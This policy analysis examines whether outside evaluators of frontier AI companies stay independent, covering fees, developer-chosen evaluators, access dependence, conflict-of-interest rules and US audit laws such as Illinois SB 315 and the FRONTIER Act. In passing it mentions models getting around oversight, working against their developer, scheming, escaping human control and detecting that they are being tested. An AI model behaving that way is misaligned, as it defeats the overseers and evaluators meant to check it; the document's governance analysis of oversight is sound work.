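The duty to report could still be worth having. The chance that officials learn of a problem is roughly the chance that an evaluator sees it multiplied by the chance that the evaluator passes it on in time. Suppose these are 80% and 30% without a duty, so officials learn of 24% of problems. If the duty raised the second figure to 95% but reduced evaluators' access enough to halve the first to 40%, officials would learn of 38%. They would be worse off only if evaluators saw fewer than about one problem in four. This calculation leaves out what the public loses when evaluators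 have less to publish.

Letting the company report first should make the duty easier to accept, since a cooperative developer could explain its own model and the evaluator would never have to bypass it. Companies would also need to face some consequence for shutting evaluators out. A listed US company must announce within four business days that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed. A similar rule could require an AI developer to notify officials whenever it ended an evaluation early or reduced an evaluator's access, including when it did so in response to a warning.

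## Whether payment, selection and dependence on access compromise evaluators

A legal duty to report would bring an evaluator's judgement to government, but that judgement might already favour the company. The organisations that examine internal models all want something from the developers, whether a fee, another invitation or, for some of their staff, a job. Risk assessments involve many close calls, and a relationship with the developer can influence how even an honest evaluator makes them.

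### How an honest report can lean

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a company's AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, and reasonable methods give answers from 1.7 to 2.2 times the old pace.

If the company pays, the evaluator has a reason to want the next contract. Its staff might check a result three times for mistakes if it makes the company look bad, but only once if it makes the company look good. Each check is good practice, but together they remove more of the errors that hurt the company than of those that favour it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically pushed findings towards what managers wanted. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs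 of fraud.

The company's choice of evaluator can distort the result even if every evaluator is incorruptible. Suppose five teams would honestly estimate the speed-up in research at 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2 times, an average of 1.94. A company that knows the teams' earlier work can invite the most sceptical one, and the government then receives an estimate of 1.7. With a team drawn at random, there would be a 40% chance of a report that research had more than doubled in pace.

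Fear of losing access affects unpaid evaluators too. A team that hopes to return might drop a line of questioning that annoyed its hosts, or open its report with the most reassuring conclusion. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted feeling this pressure while drafting their report.

Staff also move between evaluators and AI companies. An evaluator's employee who is discussing a job with a developer has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it, and one who has just left a developer may still own shares in it or put too much trust in a former colleague's explanation. But former employees also know which records to ask for and which official procedures are ignored in practice. An evaluator that refused to hire them would lower its risk of missing a conflict of interest, but it would be more likely to miss a problem with the model.

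### METR's donors and free tokens

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. It relies mainly on donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so METR's annual budget has not necessarily grown fivefold. METR plans to spend the money on work including tracking recursive self-improvement, testing monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

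METR received its first large institutional funding through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It also receives some government money, through support from UK AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its list of supporters gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much METR depends on any one of them.

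METR does accept what it calls significant free tokens (free use of the companies' models). It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, which makes them a general subsidy. OpenAI's credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, or roughly 0.6% of the $71 million, so METR could probably have bought that much computing itself. But METR can't use donations to buy access to a model that its developer doesn't sell, and its work on internal models depends far more on that access than on free tokens.

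Evaluators' donors may have financial ties to AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Much of the money has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long funded work on risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to an environmental inspector funded by charities whose donors owned shares in oil companies.

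The comparison is fair as far as appearances go. The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less, and some outsiders probably would. But Bak-Coleman doesn't show that a donor has influenced a finding, and he says his argument is about structure, not anyone's intentions. A donor who owns shares in a developer and gives to METR is also paying for research that could embarrass that developer. This is a weaker tie than a fee from the company itself, because it would influence a report only if the donor cared about that report and METR knew it.

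### The other evaluators' ties

Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment for their six-week pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and temporary workspace. It must also approve each embedded staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest issues.

The pilot's timing creates another pressure, because Transluce may be writing about OpenAI's tests while negotiating with OpenAI for better access to them. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

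Apollo Research takes the opposite view of payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and won't take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it. Apollo presents this as a temporary arrangement until the field develops other ways to pay evaluators.

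An evaluator that charges market-rate fees won't close because a foundation changes its priorities, as one that relies on donations might. But it still wants a second contract, even if its fee is fixed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors who publish an unfavourable report have to wonder whether they will lose business.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Anthropic said it did this because the work was important and urgent and no settled system existed for funding it. The two companies also have a much larger business relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, a practice built around Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. According to Tom's Guide, each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

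This tie is probably more troubling than the fee. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt AI, including Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could damage its sales. Faculty's researchers might never think about this, and they may have skills that the nonprofits lack. But an official would have good reason to want a second opinion before relying on a reassuring report from Faculty.

Goodfire has links to both OpenAI and a rival. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it believed it could be more valuable without a sale. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's embedded work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to keep OpenAI happy because OpenAI might want to buy it again.

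*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, it partly owns a company that is examining its competitor, OpenAI. Any bias would probably be against OpenAI, which might make a harsh report hard to interpret. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

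In each of these arrangements, the developer chose its evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts regard this as a concern in itself. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI could also dictate terms to its four assessors, giving them very different amounts of time and access. Even so, a company that wanted lenient reviews could have chosen less critical organisations. Companies can still abuse this choice by replacing a critical evaluator the next year without explaining why.

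### The September open letter

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of evaluators proposed rules for these relationships. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from an association of twelve research organisations, including METR and Transluce. It calls on all frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, and makes five demands:

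1. Evaluators should be independent, control what they publish, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
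3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak promptly to the company's board and "other privileged oversight bodies", and publish after a time-limited process that removes only information such as trade secrets, personal data and security details.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The protection should cover lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that continues after a critical report.
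5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The forum's page lists more than 100 signatories, while other reports put the number above 200. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yejin Choi; Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League; and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. All signed in a personal capacity, but several work for organisations that would gain if the demands were met, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and staff of METR, SecureBio and AVERI. Their interest doesn't make the demands wrong, and many of the academic signatories have no obvious stake in an evaluation business.

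Companies could still pay evaluators under the letter's demands. Apollo's market-rate fees would be acceptable as long as they didn't depend on the results. Accenture's position is much harder to defend under the first demand, because its joint business group with Anthropic appears to count as other significant business. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is less clear-cut, since a minority stake is not necessarily ownership or control.

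The letter also doesn't ask for evaluators to be chosen randomly or independently. The demand for several organisations would help, because a company would find it harder to pick five lenient examiners than one, but the company would still draw up the list. The phrase "other privileged oversight bodies" could include a regulator, and a contract that explicitly included one would give officials the confidential route that current published terms lack.

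### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on whether such ties distort reports took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the outside auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared plants that kept this system with plants whose auditors worked under new rules. They assigned plants to the two groups at random, so a difference between the groups was unlikely to result from certain kinds of plants volunteering for stricter auditing.

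The new rules made four changes:

| Change in Gujarat | What it did | Prospects for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Stopped a plant from choosing a lenient auditor | Partial, because few evaluators share a speciality |
| Central payment | Stopped the auditor from depending on the plant for its fee | Good, if someone sets up a fund |
| Repeat checks | Gave auditors reason to expect that someone would notice a false reading | Good for calculations and records, weaker for judgements |
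| Pay for accuracy | Rewarded auditors whose readings matched the checks | Poor, except for claims that someone can later test |

Auditors under the new rules were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limits. This more honest reporting also led the plants to pollute less. The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest change to copy. A few developers could pay into a fund, which would pay evaluators a set rate whatever they found. This doesn't require many auditors, and Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government money in the long term.

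Random assignment is harder with few evaluators, and perhaps three organisations could credibly study whether a model is working against its developer. Drawing one of the three at random would still reduce a company's chance of getting its favourite from certainty to one in three. However, a new team would lack experience with the company and need time to learn how it works. METR changed its view of Anthropic's research bottlenecks several times during 11 weeks of study. A reasonable compromise would be to let a company keep one long-term evaluator and have a second drawn at random for a shorter visit.

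Repeat checks would suit much of the evidence in AI evaluations. A second team could go back to the company's machines and redo some of the first team's analyses. Suppose a report depends on 40 analyses and 5 contain a serious mistake. If the second team repeats 10 at random, the chance that it finds at least one of the mistakes is

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.78.

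Repeating only four analyses would give a chance of about 43%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a partial check can be useful. Such a check would also give the first team a reason to be careful, as long as nobody knew in advance which analyses the second team would choose. But more outsiders would see sensitive records, and companies would probably object.

Evaluators can be paid for accuracy only if someone can check their claims afterwards. An inspector can check a reported emissions figure by measuring the chimney again, but nobody can check an estimate of the probability that a model would have escaped human control in this way. Some claims can be checked, such as forecasts of how well the next model will score on a test or whether a monitor will miss a certain kind of attack. A fund could score these forecasts and reward accuracy, though generous rewards might draw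 effort away from the less testable questions that matter more to a government.

The Gujarat case also differs from AI because a polluting plant there had reason to fear that the state might penalise it if auditors reported its pollution accurately. An AI developer in the United States currently faces no comparable penalty for crossing a threshold it set itself, so more accurate reports might change its behaviour less.

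### Rating agencies and Boeing's own inspectors

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when the number of examiners grows but the companies they examine still choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate how safe these were. A bank could ask several agencies for an early opinion and hire the one that offered the best rating. A strict agency risked losing business to a more lenient one, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later lost much of their value.

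Frontier developers can't easily shop around like this while so few evaluators are qualified, but that may change. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 during 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, expects an "influx of capital" into the field, but warns that evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue could start to rubber-stamp their work. More evaluators would ease the shortage of skilled people, but if developers still choose their own evaluators, it would also be easier for them to find a lenient one.

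The Boeing case is closer to embedded evaluation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the agency's work of certifying the company's aircraft. These employees reported to Boeing managers who were responsible for delivering aircraft. After fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, investigators found that some of these employees had felt pressure from the company, and that the FAA had not fully understood the flight-control software involved.

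METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position because METR employs them and Anthropic can't promote or dismiss them. The second finding about Boeing is more relevant here. The FAA had handed over so much of the work that it struggled to judge what Boeing told it. A government that relied entirely on evaluators could lose the ability to notice when a report was wrong, or never acquire it. Evaluators can become similarly dependent on a company, since they learn how it works largely from its own researchers.

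### What public disagreement can show

Evaluators can answer their critics by pointing to findings that the companies they evaluate would not have wanted. METR, for example, publicly doubted Anthropic's claim to be below its research threshold and published unflattering results about GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic is good but limited evidence of its independence. One of Anthropic's co-founders had reached many of the same conclusions, so the company did not have to tolerate a hostile report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic planned an initial public offering later that month, which could be the largest ever. Investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast as before. METR's complaint that Anthropic's public report had understated the speed-up was less convenient for the company. A finding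 that Anthropic had ignored a dangerous fault would have tested the relationship more.

Readers also can't see disagreements that were settled before publication, so if METR had softened a conclusion, they would not know how strong the first version was. METR's November study included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which helps. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but they also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether METR had been too gentle or too alarmist.

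Publishing disagreements within the evaluation team would be an improvement. NDTV reports that METR acknowledged some disagreement among its staff, along with uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. An official would learn more from a table of each researcher's private estimate, written down before anyone at the company had seen a draft. If the final figure was lower than nearly all of these estimates, the official could ask why.

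### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, relies heavily on disclosure, but Bak-Coleman argues that its questions are too narrow. The employment question asks whether anyone on the evaluation works for the company or a direct competitor at the same time. Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of researchers with ties to companies they evaluated. One member of METR's team for the Anthropic study was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" on simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job. The third example is a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and later co-wrote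 a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated one of OpenAI's models.

Past consulting on persuasion seems to give an evaluator little reason to go easy on a model's handling of mental health. Job talks during an evaluation are much more troubling, because the company is considering hiring someone who is evaluating it. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report for this case, so readers could learn about the talks even though the checklist question didn't cover them. But readers still can't tell from the disclosures how much to discount the report, or which parts of it the person influenced.

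Longer look-back periods would close the most obvious gap. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, counts interests as relevant if they fall within the 48 months before a paper's submission. In medicine, two American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant tie, including one to a competing product's maker, join the discussion but not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain how a training system works and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

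Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move from a company to an auditor or from an auditor to a company. They would combine these with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement, so that a company couldn't shop for a favourable auditor.

An evaluator can easily enforce a cooling-off period for new arrivals, because it decides who works on what. Someone from OpenAI could spend the first year examining other companies, although that would replace one possible bias with another. Enforcing one for people who leave is harder, because the evaluator would have to ask staff to promise not to join a company for, say, a year after examining it. The companies pay much better, and some good researchers would refuse. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, so losing even three or four would affect its work.

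Evaluators' staff may also own shares in the companies they evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their equity until after a certain period. Someone could therefore join an evaluator in good faith and still have much of their wealth tied up in their former employer. Apollo's rule of keeping such people off evaluations of that company deals with this, as long as the evaluator has enough other staff.

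### Pooled money and dependence on access

Koivula and Tlaie find a hopeful precedent in nineteenth-century Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a name that now refers to a large system of independent safety inspection. The owners shared the cost, so no single owner was the inspector's only customer. Because the association also insured the boilers, it had its own reason to find the dangerous ones.

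AI developers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their revenue or their spending on computing power. Its managers would hire evaluators and set their fees, so no single company could cut off an evaluator's income. But if payments were voluntary, a company could leave after a bad report, and if the companies appointed the managers, they could collectively choose evaluators they found agreeable. A single fund could also leave evaluators without other funding if its managers disliked their methods. METR is less exposed to this last risk because its money comes from a mixture of foundations, individuals and governments, though Bak-Coleman's objection about donors still applies.

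None of this funding guarantees evaluators access. METR already takes no fee from developers, yet it let Anthropic review and edit the public summary of its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, with METR approving the final text. Even an unpaid evaluator with $71 million needs someone at the company to issue a badge and open an account. Dependence on access may be the most persistent of the four pressures, because it would remain after reforms to the other three.

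Longer agreements would reduce the pressure that dependence on access puts on evaluators. If a company promised two years of access in advance, and had to give written reasons for ending it early, evaluators could publish a critical report in the first year without putting the second year's work at risk. Having several evaluators at the same company would also help, because removing only the one that had found a fault would look odd. A company could still answer requests slowly or stop volunteering information without breaking the agreement.

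Transluce's work at OpenAI is an early chance to see how dependence on access affects an evaluator. Its report on the pilot will list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and broader access is planned for 2027. If the report is critical and OpenAI still widens access, other evaluators will have some reason to speak more freely. If the planned access is reduced or cancelled, officials should ask both organisations why.

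## Licensing auditors and requiring audits by law

Outside evaluators currently work inside AI companies by invitation, under contracts that the companies can decline to renew. Under a licensing system, a government could refuse a licence to an organisation that lacked skilled staff or had close ties to the industry. It could also check a licence holder's work and revoke the licence if the work was poor. A licensed auditor would still need a company's invitation unless the law also required companies to admit licence holders.

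### Regulatory markets

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to bring them about. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the main auditing bill now before Congress draws on this idea.

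Suppose a government wants fewer break-ins by AI agents. One regulator might require its clients to monitor everything their agents do, while another might require its clients to run agents on isolated machines. If agents run by the second regulator's clients committed far more break-ins, the government could withdraw that regulator's licence without needing to know in advance which method was better.

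The idea works less well for rare disasters. Suppose a poor regulator supervises five companies, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one in five years is

0.98^25 ≈ 0.60.

The bad regulator would therefore probably have a clean record when its licence came up for renewal. These figures are invented, but no government would want to wait for a catastrophe to learn which regulators were bad. It would have to judge their methods instead, which would take many of the experts that licensing was meant to save it from hiring.

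### Who must be audited, and who gets the report

The table compares the American measures of 2026. Under all of them, the company picks its own auditor and normally pays for the work.

| Measure | Applies to | Internal models | Auditor's access | Who gets the report | Maximum penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state designation | Depends on the audit | By agreement with the company | No duty to send audit reports to the state | None |
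| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit, from 2029 | Depends on the audit | By agreement with the company | The audited company | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Yes | All materials "reasonably necessary" | The public and two state offices, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
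| FRONTIER Act bill, compliance audit | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yes | Materials, records, staff and systems | The public and officials; the Commerce Department also gets an unredacted copy | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act bill, licensed verifier | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Yes | The same, with records unredacted | The Commerce Department and the company at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | $1 million per violation per day |
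| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Depends on the company | By agreement with the company | No legal duty to send it to anyone | None |

### California's lists of approved auditors

California has started by setting rules for auditors in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". The criteria must cover an applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk, its conflicts of interest and its freedom from the audited company's control. A designated organisation can charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on what it finds. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

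No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. Each designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, so officials may learn nothing from these reports about a company's internal models.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date it will be illegal to offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state attorney general. Auditors can't retaliate against employees who blow the whistle.

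AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while they are auditing it. A METR team member was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November study, which would break this rule if the study were a covered audit. It probably wouldn't be, because SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR was measuring the speed of research, which no California law limits. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but legislators removed that rule.

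Justine Gluck, an AI policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards later audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia has also passed a law on verification organisations, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the law imposes no requirements.

### Illinois's annual audit

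Illinois has made audits compulsory without licensing the auditors, the reverse of California's approach. Its law, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not need an auditor until 1 January 2028.

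The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other. For instance, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic owned part of it. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude Accenture, whose main tie to Anthropic is a joint business rather than a shareholding.

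The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. The audit covers internal models, because the framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of them, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The same part forbids materially misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could therefore look into a dispute like the one over Anthropic's August report, in which the company gave the public a more reassuring account of its research threshold than it gave METR.

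The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, but Illinois officials have no such right. The company sends a redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and can keep its redactions even if they ask for the auditor's report. Officials would know what kind of information the company had removed and why, since the law requires an explanation, but they could not learn from the audit what the auditor had read in the unredacted versions.

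The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that refused an audit could probably afford the fine, although it would have to explain the refusal to customers and investors.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

The FRONTIER Act would combine licensing with mandatory audits and a right of access. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it in committee in early September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

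The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed the draft because it would have overridden many state laws. The new bill would override a narrower set, mainly new state rules on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

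Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would get companies to fix problems. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

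A verifier would lose its licence if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep the licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the company then failed to apply. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults in writing.

The standard it would apply is much vaguer. A company's safeguards would be acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the safeguards meet this standard, because one might expect the model to speed up medical research far more than the other does.

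Suppose a licensed verifier had been working at the company in the earlier example, whose unreleased March model had doubled the pace of research by May. The verifier would normally report at least every six months, sending the full report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. If it decided in May that its last favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send both a supplemental report. If it found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or internal use.

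But a jump in capability would not trigger a supplemental report by itself. The verifier would have to conclude that safeguards or proposed fixes were no longer adequate, or that the company had told the government something untrue. If it thought the safeguards were still adequate, it could wait to mention the doubling until its next regular report, which might be nearly six months away. It might omit the doubling even then, because the bill defines catastrophic risk about as narrowly as California does. Congress could close most of this gap by also requiring a supplemental report when a model may have crossed a threshold in the company's own framework.

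King supports the bill but points out two other gaps. A developer needs both high revenue and high spending to count as "very large", so a company that had spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would not need a licensed verifier. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but could not lower it, even if better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing.

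### The White House accord

In the accord they signed in September 2026, six companies promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but no licensing system or right of access backs that promise, and each company decides what counts as keeping it. OpenAI presented its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments, although one pilot bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. A signatory can therefore claim to have kept its promise even if its evaluator tells the government nothing about its unreleased models.

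The accord was faster, however. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators within two months of it, while Illinois's mandatory audits are still more than a year away.

### Professional standards and a body to enforce them

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions on matters such as access, conflicts of interest and control of the analysis. An official can use an evaluator's completed checklist to see whether a company restricted the work, but the checklist is less useful for judging the quality of the work. A team with wide access and full editorial control could still rely on results from a model that had detected it was being tested.

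AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators have no licence that could be revoked if they fill in the checklist carelessly. California could change that, because SB 813 requires the agency to consider standards that auditors and other experts have already published. If the agency adopted AEF-1's conditions, an organisation that broke them could lose its designation. Before adopting them, the agency should extend the employment question to cover recent jobs.

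Brundage and colleagues propose enforcing standards through a supervisory body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal showed that accountants could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which sets auditing standards, inspects the firms regularly and can fine them or bar them from this work. The SEC oversees the board. A levy on listed companies provides most of the board's funding, so it does not depend on any single auditor or client.

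Routine inspection matters because nobody may complain about a lenient audit. California's agency can investigate alleged violations, but a company that received a lenient report has no reason to allege one, and outsiders would not have seen the evidence. Inspectors from an AI version of the accounting board could open the auditor's files without waiting for a complaint and repeat some of its analyses. With about five frontier developers and two reports a year from each, they could inspect all ten or so reports.

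The inspectors would need the same rare skills as the auditors, and many would be former colleagues of the people they inspected. They would also need some political independence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences. This could make verifiers cautious about findings that embarrass the administration.

### When a checklist replaces an investigation

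An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a company did what it promised, so a company that promises little will find the audit easier to pass. King compares this kind of audit to a professor checking that an essay answers the question without judging its argument. He thinks a light check makes sense for developers below the top tier. Illinois, however, gives the largest developers the same check as the others.

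Even a simple compliance audit can find serious faults. An auditor could have looked for the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters by comparing the filters' records with the protection the company had promised, without settling difficult questions about a model's intentions.

The FRONTIER Act would require more of its licensed verifiers, who would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. But a verifier could lose its licence for departing from its approved plan if the departure seriously impaired its work. A cautious verifier might therefore keep running the approved tests even after the evidence suggested testing something else. The regulations could reduce this risk by requiring each verifier to reserve part of its time, perhaps a quarter, for questions not listed in advance.

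### Shopping for a lenient auditor

King expects competition to improve the verifiers, because no developer will want one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. That preference is also the best reason to worry, because a strict verifier asks for more records and finds more to fix, so it will often be slower and cost more than a lenient one.

The threat of losing a licence would discourage auditors from favouring their clients, but only if officials could recognise a bad report. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check whether an earlier finding could be reproduced. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were. Illinois has neither safeguard. A company there can't pay for a favourable result, but it can replace a critical auditor after a year with one whose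 previous reports it preferred.

Random assignment was one of the reforms that together made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat. A licensing system could easily include it, because the government would already have a list of qualified organisations. The Under Secretary could choose the verifier at random, or let the company reject one name from a list of three.

### Too few qualified people

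According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because objective standards for AI auditing did not exist. She expected a registry without standards to produce audits of questionable quality and create distrust. Her description of the field is fair as of 2026. But the law gives the agency until 2029 to open the registry, and the working groups that SB 813 requires could produce usable standards by then.

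Illinois's deadline applies whether or not enough auditors exist. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, since it would not require very large developers to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. But licensing a single small organisation would set the deadline for every company, and a year later that organisation could lack room for them all.

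Verifiers could subcontract parts of the work while remaining responsible for all of it. For example, an accounting firm might examine a company's internal controls and hire Apollo Research to look for scheming. This would use scarce specialists efficiently. King hopes the new market will attract engineers from the big AI companies, along with people from insurance and government safety institutes. But the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, and some of those engineers will still own shares in their old employers, so verifiers may find it hardest to hire the people with the most relevant experience.

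### Legal protection from a weak audit

Companies have more reason to seek an audit if it helps them in court. SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers of certified models an affirmative defence against some claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An affirmative defence can defeat a lawsuit even if the person suing proves the basic facts. A company could have bought a certificate from a lenient organisation and used it to defend itself against lawsuits from people its model had harmed.

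Legislators removed that defence. Under the law they passed, an audit that followed a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A court can therefore give a thorough audit some weight and a superficial one very little. This seems a sensible compromise, although a jury may find it hard to tell the two apart.

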